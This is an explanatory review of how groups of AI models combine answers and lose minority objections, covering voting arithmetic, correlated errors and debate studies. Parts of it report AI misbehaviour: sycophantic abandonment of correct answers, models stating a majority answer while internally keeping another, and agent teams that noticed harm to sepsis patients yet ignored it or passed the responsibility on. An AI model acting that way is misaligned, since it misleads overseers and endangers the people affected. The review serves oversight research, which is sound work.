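# Preserving Dissent When Several AI Models Decide Together

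## How groups of models reach one answer, and what happens to the minority

In multi-model deliberation, several AI models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, and a rule reduces their answers to one. Suppose three models examine the same medical scan. Two report nothing concerning, and the third raises the possibility of cancer. A program counts the votes and shows the user "nothing concerning", without showing that one model disagreed or why.

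Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) use a similar example in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* and point out that people now assemble such panels on demand, by asking a second and third model or by asking one model repeatedly. Members of these panels often disagree. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran a panel of three small and now rather old models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of discussion on each of 1,754 benchmark questions, the panel was split 2:1 on 686 of them (39%). In 175 of those splits, about one in four, the outvoted model had the correct answer.

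Dissent here means an answer or objection, stated or unstated, that has fewer supporters in the group than the group's answer. The overseer is the person or body that receives the group's output and can accept, question or reverse it.

### Ways of combining answers

Majority vote is the simplest rule, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) calls it the "natural first instinct". Each model answers alone, and the program returns the most frequent answer. It leaves out the models' reasons and the vote count, so the user can't tell a 3:0 result from a 2:1 result. Some designs weight each vote by the model's stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one comparison in which weights adjusted for the models' usual overconfidence did slightly better than raw weights or plain counting. With weighted votes, one confident model can outvote the others,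 but the program still returns only one answer.

In a debate, the models see each other's answers and reasons and may change their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual form. Each model first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question again with its peers' answers from the previous round, and gives a new answer. After the last round, a majority vote decides the group's answer. The vote counts only the final answers, so an objection that a model held at the start and later gave up is recorded only in the transcript.

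Experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that debate often doesn't produce a better final answer than a vote, a benefit that might have justified losing those early objections. They tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote without any discussion 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate beat voting on some individual benchmarks, including medical questions, but most of the gain over a single model came from counting several answers.

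A third design hands the arguments to a judge model, which decides the answer. Unlike a vote, a judge can side with the minority because the minority's reasons are better. It is less clear whether judges do this well. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* reports an experiment in which a judge decided only when the members disagreed, and there the judge beat a majority vote. He et al. got the opposite result: when GPT-4o read the records of their 686 split debates, it overturned the majority 164 times, 70 times rightly and 94 times wrongly. A judge also replaces the panel's disagreement with one model's opinion, so the user does not learn how the members divided. That opinion carries the model's biases, such as a preference for whichever argument comes in a certain position.

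Some systems have the models discuss the question, without voting, until none of them objects or they reach a limit on rounds. A consensus reached this way contains no dissent by definition, so the result alone doesn't show whether the models agreed at once or kept arguing until the last objector gave in.

When the answers are probabilities, the common method is to average them. Schoenegger and colleagues averaged 12 language models' forecasts of real-world events. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites their work as a precedent for its own comparison of voting and deliberation. An outlier has more influence under averaging than under voting, because it moves the result. But the average doesn't show how much the forecasts differed. Forecasts of 90%, 90% and 30% average to 70%, and so do three forecasts of 70%, though an overseer might want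 to handle the two cases differently.

All of these losses can be avoided. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, built a system that outputs a packet containing the chosen option, the remaining objections, the conditions for reopening the question, and a minority report. A minority report is a written statement of the dissenting answer and its reasons, delivered with the group's decision. Whether a minority report is worth producing depends on what its reader can learn from the dissent.

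### Detection and correction

Dissent may help an overseer detect an error or correct it. Detection works if groups that split are wrong more often than groups that agree, because a split is then a reason to check the answer, whoever turns out to be right. Correction is possible if the dissenter has the right answer, which the overseer should then adopt.

Detecting errors through dissent and correcting them require different evidence. Evidence for detection comes from comparing the group's error rates on split and unanimous votes. For correction, the measure is the minority-correct rate, the share of split votes in which the minority's answer is true. A split can signal an error without supplying the right answer, as when both sides choose wrong options on a five-option question.

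The one-in-four figure from He and colleagues is how often the lone model was right when it disagreed with the other two. By their count, always siding with the lone model would have corrected 175 answers and spoiled 511, which would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. The figure doesn't show whether disagreement helps detect errors, because that would require knowing the error rate on questions where all three models agreed.

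### Condorcet's theorem and three voters

The mathematics of majority votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a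 group of 101.

For three voters the chance of a correct majority is 3p² − 2p³. Take three models that are each right 90% of the time, and put 1,000 two-option questions to them. If their errors are independent, the expected results are these:

| Votes | Questions | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | right |
| Two right, one wrong | 243 | right |
| One right, two wrong | 27 | wrong |
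| All three wrong | 1 | wrong |

The group is right on 972 of the 1,000 questions, while any one member is right on 900. The members all agree on 730 questions and are wrong on one of them, an error rate of about 0.14%. They split on the other 270, and the group's answer is wrong on 27 of those, or 10%.

The dissenter is wrong nine times out of ten, but dissent is still a very useful warning. The group is about 73 times as likely to be wrong after a split vote as after a unanimous one, and 27 of its 28 errors are among the 270 split questions. An overseer with a reliable way of checking answers could re-examine just over a quarter of the questions and catch nearly every error. Always taking the dissenter's side instead would correct 27 answers but make 243 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 97.2% to 75.6%.

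How strongly a split vote warns of error depends on how accurate the members are. At 60% accuracy, the same three voters split on 72% of questions. The majority is wrong in 40% of those splits, but the group is also wrong in 23% of its unanimous votes, so a split is a much weaker warning and agreement is much less reassuring.

Larger panels are also more likely to disagree. If K independent members are each right with probability p, the chance of any disagreement is 1 − pᴷ − (1−p)ᴷ, which approaches 1 as K grows. At 90% accuracy, it is 27% for three members and 88% for twenty. Sasahara and colleagues count only splits with at least two members on each side. Even by that measure, a panel of twenty such members splits 61% of the time, although its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. In a panel that large, knowing only that someone disagreed is almost useless as a warning, so the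 overseer needs to know how many members did.

### The margin rule

Suppose h members vote for answer A and k members for answer B. If A is true, then h particular members were right and k were wrong, which has probability pʰ(1−p)ᵏ. If B is true, the same votes have probability (1−p)ʰpᵏ. Dividing one by the other gives

(p/(1−p))ʰ⁻ᵏ

and if the two answers were equally likely before the vote, these are the odds that A is correct. The size of the panel has dropped out and only the margin, h − k, remains. Each vote against cancels one vote in favour.

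If each member is 90% accurate, each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by nine. A 3:0 vote has odds of 729 to 1. A 2:1 vote has odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which is the reliability of a single member. A 3:2 vote also has odds of 9 to 1, and a 4:1 vote has the same odds as a 3:0 vote. On these assumptions, the user who received "nothing concerning" from a divided panel of three had only the assurance that a single model would have given, and could have known this if the answer had included the vote count.

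List (2004) points out an odd consequence of this in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. A jury that votes 507 to 493 is more likely to be right than one that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Most people will resist that conclusion. One reasonable way to do so is to drop the assumption that anyone knows p beforehand and treat the vote itself as evidence about p, as Romeijn and Atkinson do in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. The size of the jury then matters along with the margin, because a nearly even split among a thousand jurors suggests that they are little more reliable than coin tosses.

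List adds two qualifications that bear on dissent. The first is that the vote multiplies the claim's prior odds, so an unlikely claim needs a larger margin. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a thousand needs a margin of six votes from 90% accurate voters to reach a probability of 99%.

The other qualification is that when members are better at recognising one answer than the other, a lone objector is sometimes more likely to be right than the majority. For example, three models might each pass 99% of sound scans but notice only 60% of real problems, so they raise false alarms much less often than they miss problems. A vote of two for "fine" and one for "problem" is then nearly ten times as likely when there is a problem as when there isn't. If problems and sound scans are equally common, the outvoted model is right about 91% of the time. If only one scan in ten has a problem,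 it is right about half the time. The margin rule would have given the dissenter's vote the same weight as any other.

Most voters can also be wrong for the same reason. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues give the standard example in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a crowd often answers yes, and the people who know it is Harrisburg are in the minority. On such a question p is below one half, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An overseer can't tell from the count alone that the majority is wrong because, as Sasahara and colleagues note, the chance of a split is the same whether the members are right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time. To correct errors rather than just detect them, the overseer has to look at something besides the count, such as the arguments or the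 dissenter's past record.

### Independence

All of this arithmetic depends on voters making independent errors, which keeping them apart does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never communicate may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned to interpret it the same way, in which case one voter's error makes the others' errors more likely. Language models trained on much the same text are an obvious example.

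Real panels can gain far less from voting than independent judges would. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of other models' answers. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, close to the 90% in the worked example. Three independent judges of that quality would reach about 97% by majority vote, but the best of the study's ten three-judge panels reached only 89.61%. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, asked separately to pick stocks, erred together so consistently that the three carried as much information as 1.03 independent voters.

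How much weight a split or unanimous vote deserves in practice therefore depends on how independent the members are, whether human or machine. The members of these two panels voted without conferring. Discussion makes votes even less independent, because members then respond to one another as well as to whatever they already had in common.

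## How objections disappear during discussion

A debate can end in a unanimous wrong vote even though one member began with the right answer. Suppose the model that correctly suspected cancer reads its two peers' reports and answers "nothing concerning" in the second round. The vote is now 3:0 instead of 2:1, so the overseer no longer sees the correct answer or the disagreement that would have been a reason to check.

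### Correct answers lost in debate

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that debate a question fail to settle on a right answer that at least one of them started with. They ran five-round debates among two or three models, using Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mix of the two, and looked at questions on which the models disagreed at first and at least one was right. With two debaters, 55% to 63% of these debates ended without all the models choosing the right answer on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The failure rate was 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. With three debaters, it was 27% to 52% across both tests. These figures overstate how often objections disappear, because they include debates in which a model was still defending the right answer at the end.

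Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. They had another model, GPT-5-mini, score each debater from 0 to 100 on how far it echoed its peers instead of reasoning for itself. Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, this score correlated at 0.90 with the rate at which debaters abandoned correct answers. Some of that correlation comes from overlap between the two measures, since a debater that switches to a peer's wrong answer can raise both.

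Their experiment with personas is better evidence of causation, though the effects are small. They used prompts to place each debater on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers.

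A model may also drop a right answer just because a program asks it to answer again. To separate this effect from the influence of peers, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared three kinds of revision round in teams of ten copies of one model. In ordinary debate, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third kind, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone makes models drop right answers. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the tests were maths problems with unusually large numbers and hard questions on science, logic and accounting.

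All three models scored higher with self-correction than with debate on both tests, although for Llama the difference could be chance. Qwen2.5-7B got 66.7% of the science and logic questions right after correcting itself and 60.7% after debating. On the maths problems, it scored higher after reading about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading about the problem it was solving (58.8%). Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

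Debate increased agreement among the Qwen and Llama copies. On the maths problems, an average of 67.6% of the Llama copies gave the team's most common answer after debating, against 46.5% after self-correction, with no gain in accuracy. Ministral's copies, by contrast, agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction, even though they abandoned a correct maths answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. This looks more like confusion than sycophancy, but it loses correct answers just as effectively.

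### Do models converge more than people?

Discussion is supposed to produce some agreement, so it helps to know how much human groups reach. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 recorded online discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each participant, Shao gave a separate copy of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model the answer that person held before the discussion.

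Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching model groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in a mode that reasons at length before answering. The gap was larger across all 100 groups, but about one person in five never posted, and a single silent member's initial answer can prevent unanimity. Shao chose the narrower comparison only after seeing the results. This is less worrying because a different method, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

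Shao then hid the members' messages from one another, so that they could agree only by reaching the same answer independently. In chat mode, 31.0% of groups were unanimous without messages and 87.0% with them. Discussion raised unanimity on the correct answer from 26.3% to 55.0% of groups, but it also raised unanimity on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32.0%, so the share of unanimous answers that were wrong rose from 15% to 37%. In reasoning mode, discussion had little room to help. Without messages, 91.0% of groups were unanimous, all on the correct answer, while with messages every group was unanimous but 11.7% were wrong.

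On issues with no agreed answer, the evidence is less consistent. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that discussions among models converge much more than real discussions among people. They measure the entropy of the "yes" and "no" stances in a group, which is highest when the group splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees. Their comparison is looser than Shao's because they deliberately chose ethical cases on which people were divided, which makes the human side look more diverse. Still, the model groups also began divided, because each member received an assigned stance and part of the facts. Their stances then converged over three rounds.

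The members also lost the evidence for their positions. By the end of the discussion, up to 72% of the facts important to the issue had disappeared from every member's statement. Repeated rewriting explains only part of this loss. On news topics, members running on GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the important facts when each revised its own statement alone for three rounds, and 68% when they read one another's statements. Prompting members to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but did little to preserve the facts. A dissenter can therefore still object at the end of the discussion but have little evidence left to support its objection.

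*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found hardly any convergence. Qian had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues in groups of two or three. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the members expressed, but their final choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In some two-member debates, Qian secretly told one member to oppose the other. The other then changed its choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% when neither member had this instruction.

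The different starting points may explain much of the conflict. Qian's members chose their own first answers, whereas Wan and colleagues assigned stances for theirs to defend. In the assigned-stance discussions, the final majority matched the answer the same model gives when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, so some of the "convergence" may be members drifting back to their model's usual view. Qian's members also disagreed less to begin with, because even without any instruction about tone they strongly agreed with most of what they read. But drift can't explain all the results, because when Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of AI in hiring, the models held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students did. Excess convergence is fairly well established for a puzzle with a right answer, but much less so for matters of opinion.

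### What a model still represents after giving in

When a model switches to the majority's answer, it may have reassessed the question or only changed what it says. Social psychologists draw the same distinction between private acceptance and public compliance. Some jurors, for example, vote for a verdict they disagree with. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for this difference in the internal activity of four open-weight models.

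Ni and Zou use questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain, and from Spain to Madrid. They call the middle step, Spain, the bridge. The model first answers alone, and only the questions it answers correctly go on to a second round. In that round, three scripted peers all assert the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without giving an argument, and a moderator asks the model to answer again. Nobody mentions Spain.

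Ni and Zou applied a Jacobian lens at the point where the model began its second answer. This method translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into a ranked list of the words it is disposed to produce. They checked how often the bridge (such as Spain) was among the top 100 entries, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for a control, such as a country from an unrelated question. A reading of 0 means that the bridge appeared no more often than the control, and 1 means that the bridge always appeared and the control never did.

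The table gives the share of models that switched to the peers' answer and the bridge readings for those that did. In the second version of the test, Ni and Zou replaced the model's earlier answer in the transcript with "(answer submitted)".

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Bridge reading | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
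| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models, when they gave in, still represented the bridge to their original answer while stating the majority's, but Llama hardly did. Comparisons between the rows need care because Ni and Zou read different layers in each model. Llama's prompt format also differed in that its peers' statements arrived as user messages, which may have made it more compliant.

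In the first version, "Madrid" was still in the transcript, so the model could have worked backwards from it to Spain. The second version hid that answer, and the bridge was readable in all four models, including Llama, so a model can derive it from the question alone. Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, apparently because it no longer had its own statement to rely on.

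These results don't show that the model still believes the answer is Madrid, and Ni and Zou don't claim that they do. The bridge is only a premise, and someone talked into "Rome" might still think of Spain on reading "Sagrada Família". A stronger test is whether the premise can still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the bridge's signal in models that had given in, the original answer came back in 41% of trials for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened a control instead. They chose the signal strength after seeing the results, and the difference for the larger Qwen is uncertain. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

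A low bridge reading doesn't show that a model has been persuaded, either. In one check, a coordinator ordered the models to state a wrong answer regardless of what they thought. The reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other three, though nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's 0.03 could therefore reflect persuasion or compliance.

Ni and Zou registered their hypotheses before collecting the test data, and they report what failed. They had first tried to read the answer itself, using multiple-choice letters. In a trial run, they told the model to report a particular letter. The method gave the top rank to the letter the model actually preferred in none of the 1,000 cases, so they dropped it. A planned extension to questions whose bridge is a person failed its preliminary checks. They also expected the bridge to be easier to read in models that had already committed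 to an answer, but this held only for Gemma.

In free debates among three copies of each model, Ni and Zou inferred a hidden vote from each copy's internal activity and compared the majority of those votes with the majority of the stated answers. After one round of discussion, the majority stated answer was right 71% to 81% of the time, and the majority hidden vote 69% to 79%. Reading the models' internal activity might show that a consensus is weaker than it looks, but it didn't produce better answers.

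### Persuasion or conformity

Convergence may also result from honest persuasion, which is the purpose of debate. The small Qwen copies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested abandoned 6.9% of their correct maths answers after reading their peers' answers, but corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones. In Qian's debates, changes of choice also seemed to follow stated agreement. Members that kept disagreeing after a peer's objection changed their choice at most 3.1% of the time, while members that declared strong agreement with the objection changed it in 55% to 100% of cases, although there were only 16 to 20 such cases in each type of group. In one of them, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which is a good reason to reconsider. However, declared agreement is weak evidence of honest persuasion, because a sycophantic model would also say that it strongly agreed.

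Conformity means changing a stated answer because others hold a different one, without being given a good reason. The scripted peers in Ni and Zou's experiment gave no reasons, but a peer's answer is itself evidence, so switching was not necessarily conformity. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on two-option questions. If three independent and equally accurate peers disagree with it, the margin rule gives odds of 81 to 1 that they are right, and the model should switch. If the three peers are copies that make the same mistakes, they count for little more than one vote, and the model has much less reason to switch.

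Even when deferring is reasonable, it misleads whoever counts the votes afterwards. The original 3:1 vote gave odds of 81 to 1. Once the lone dissenter defers, the overseer sees 4:0, and the margin rule would give odds of 6,561 to 1 if all four votes were independent. But the group has learned nothing new, because the fourth vote now only repeats the other three.

An experimenter can tell persuasion from conformity only by varying the reasons while keeping the peers' answers the same. Qian describes a study by Hao and colleagues that partly does this, comparing models that only reconsider their answer, models that also see their peers' stances, and models that see the full reasoning. The first group shows how often models switch without peer influence. If bare stances then cause as many switches as full arguments, the arguments have no added effect. The test would be sharper if it also attached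 bad arguments to the same answers and, in another condition, showed the arguments without revealing how many members hold each view. A model open to persuasion should switch more often for good arguments than for bad ones, whereas a conforming model should respond mainly to the size of the majority.

Some evidence suggests that a peer's argument can weaken a model's support for its position without changing its answer. Qian asked two models how far they still endorsed their earlier position, once after a peer's real reply and once after neutral filler of about the same length. When both sides were disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement was 5.81 on a seven-point scale after the real reply and 6.74 after the filler. For the other model, Inkling, the difference was only 0.13. Neither result shows whether a better argument would have had more effect than a worse one.

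### Recording answers before discussion

The evidence supports recording each model's answer and reasons before any model sees another's. If a model later changes its answer, the overseer still has the original and doesn't need to settle whether the change was honest. Recording the reasons matters because Wan and colleagues found that the facts supporting a position are gradually lost during discussion, even when the position survives.

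The best support for recording answers before discussion comes from another version of Ni and Zou's test, in which each model gave its first answer only after its peers had answered. The model had answered all of these questions correctly when asked alone, so a program that recorded its answer first would have had the right one every time. After the peers had answered, models repeated their wrong answer in 43% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

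In the usual form of debate, recording early dissent takes almost no extra work, because the program only has to save the members' opening answers. It's less clear whether members should see their own earlier answers during the discussion. Seeing them made three of the models Ni and Zou tested more resistant to their peers but made Llama less resistant.

The rule is still an inference, because none of these experiments gave an overseer the answers from before and after a discussion and measured whether that led to better decisions. The first answers are not necessarily better, since Shao's chat-mode groups agreed on the correct answer about twice as often when they could talk. But the record does preserve the original split and which members changed sides.

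### Objections that nobody raises

A record of first answers can contain only the objections that some model has formed. When models divide up a job instead of all answering the same question, a problem may fall outside every model's part. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present.

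Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers gave the job to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, in which one manager split the work among eight programmers.

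The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, and about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone is evidently a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

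To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. All three were less common in teams. Agents that noticed the harm sometimes ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Across the five models, single agents' advantage over teams averaged 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, partly because the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. The link was also weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

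Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies that didn't reliably close the gap. They tried a group chat, which helped somewhat with the two most capable models, and reviews of each programmer's work, including safety reviews. They also tried telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, and requiring programmers to take any concern to the manager.

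Two measures worked best together. The manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work, and named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than the ordinary team's with the lead alone, 15 points higher with the specification alone, and 32 points higher with both. Naming a lead seems to have helped mainly because someone then tested the whole program and repaired it. The specification didn't lead to more testing, and probably just made each programmer more cautious.

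The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the news recommender, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An ethics lead with authority over the whole team was enough to raise the ethical ratings of Claude Opus 4.1's teams above those of a single agent. All the teams ran on Claude models, so it is not yet known whether naming a lead works as well with other companies' models.

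## What a unanimous or split vote says about the chance of error

Once a program has recorded the members' answers, an overseer can use disagreement to detect errors without asking who is right. For three independent models that are each right 90% of the time, a split vote is about 73 times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one. The ratio is that high because independent models almost never all make the same mistake, but real models quite often do.

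### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a public HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

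Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between models with the same architecture. Even after accounting for these similarities, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Kim and colleagues suggest that models that look different may be converging in their outputs. The questions may also be part of the cause, since the ones strong models still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

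Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, as a benchmark of Colombian law shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions. Fifteen voters with the same average accuracy (about 75%) and independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time. Four of the models did better alone than the vote did, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

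At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't justify Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively "know" the answer.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes expresses how much a panel loses through correlated errors. Score each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If n members are each right with probability p and err independently, the variance of their average score is p(1−p)/n, which shrinks as the panel grows. Now let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both members err on exactly the same questions. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows by adding up the variances and covariances,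 the variance of the average becomes

p(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n

The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. In one test, the models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. The average correlation between two judges' errors (ρ) was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or about two independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge scored 95.5% and Kohli's simulation of judges with independent errors scored 99.5%. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 here.

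The result was similar on a harder test, in which the judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

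*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a related limit on accuracy. In its mathematical model, whether an AI model answers a question correctly depends on a hidden score. This score combines a component shared by all the models, which pushes them towards the right or the wrong answer together, with randomness specific to each model. A larger panel averages out the randomness but not the shared component. If every model is 90% accurate and the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.5, the majority would be wrong on about 3.5% of questions even with an unlimited number of models.

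The effective number of votes is easy to over-interpret. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if the members' errors have equal variance. Zhang adds that correlations between pairs don't fully determine the accuracy of a majority of three, which also depends on how often all three are right together. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

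Treating nine correlated judges as about two independent votes corrects the overconfidence a unanimous vote can create. If nine judges are each 90% accurate and independent, the margin rule gives odds of 387 million to 1 that a 9:0 verdict is correct. For two independent votes on the same side, the odds are 81 to 1. Nobody should act on the larger figure when the judges are correlated, and the smaller one is only a rough guide to what their agreement is worth.

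The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Kohli found a much smaller difference on the sentence test, 0.44 against 0.39. The three most correlated pairs there were all models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

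Even a real fall in correlation may do little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%, and at 0.26, both accept 3.3%. The lower correlation removes about a fifth of the shared errors, but lower accuracy in the second model could easily cancel that gain.

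Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair's shared errors makes more sense than relying on the models having different makers.

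### Error rates at different levels of agreement

Splits can still be useful warnings when errors are correlated. On Kohli's sentence test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. On the 681 questions where the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, about four times as often as when the vote was unanimous. These split votes accounted for about 251 of the panel's 280 errors.

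All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. On 29 of these they chose the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split among wrong labels. An overseer who reviewed split votes would have checked those 22 answers, even though no judge had the right one.

The results were similar on the 305 Colombian law questions. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, while the majority vote was wrong on about 48. The models therefore disagreed on at least 43 of the questions the majority got wrong. But they also disagreed on many that it got right, since they disagreed on at least 205 questions in total. In at least one set of debates, a split vote gave no extra warning of error.

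Unanimous answers are much less reliable when the questions are hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed in the first round. On three tests, the candidates agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth, much harder test, they agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An overseer who had learned to trust unanimity from the easier tests would have been badly misled on the harder one.

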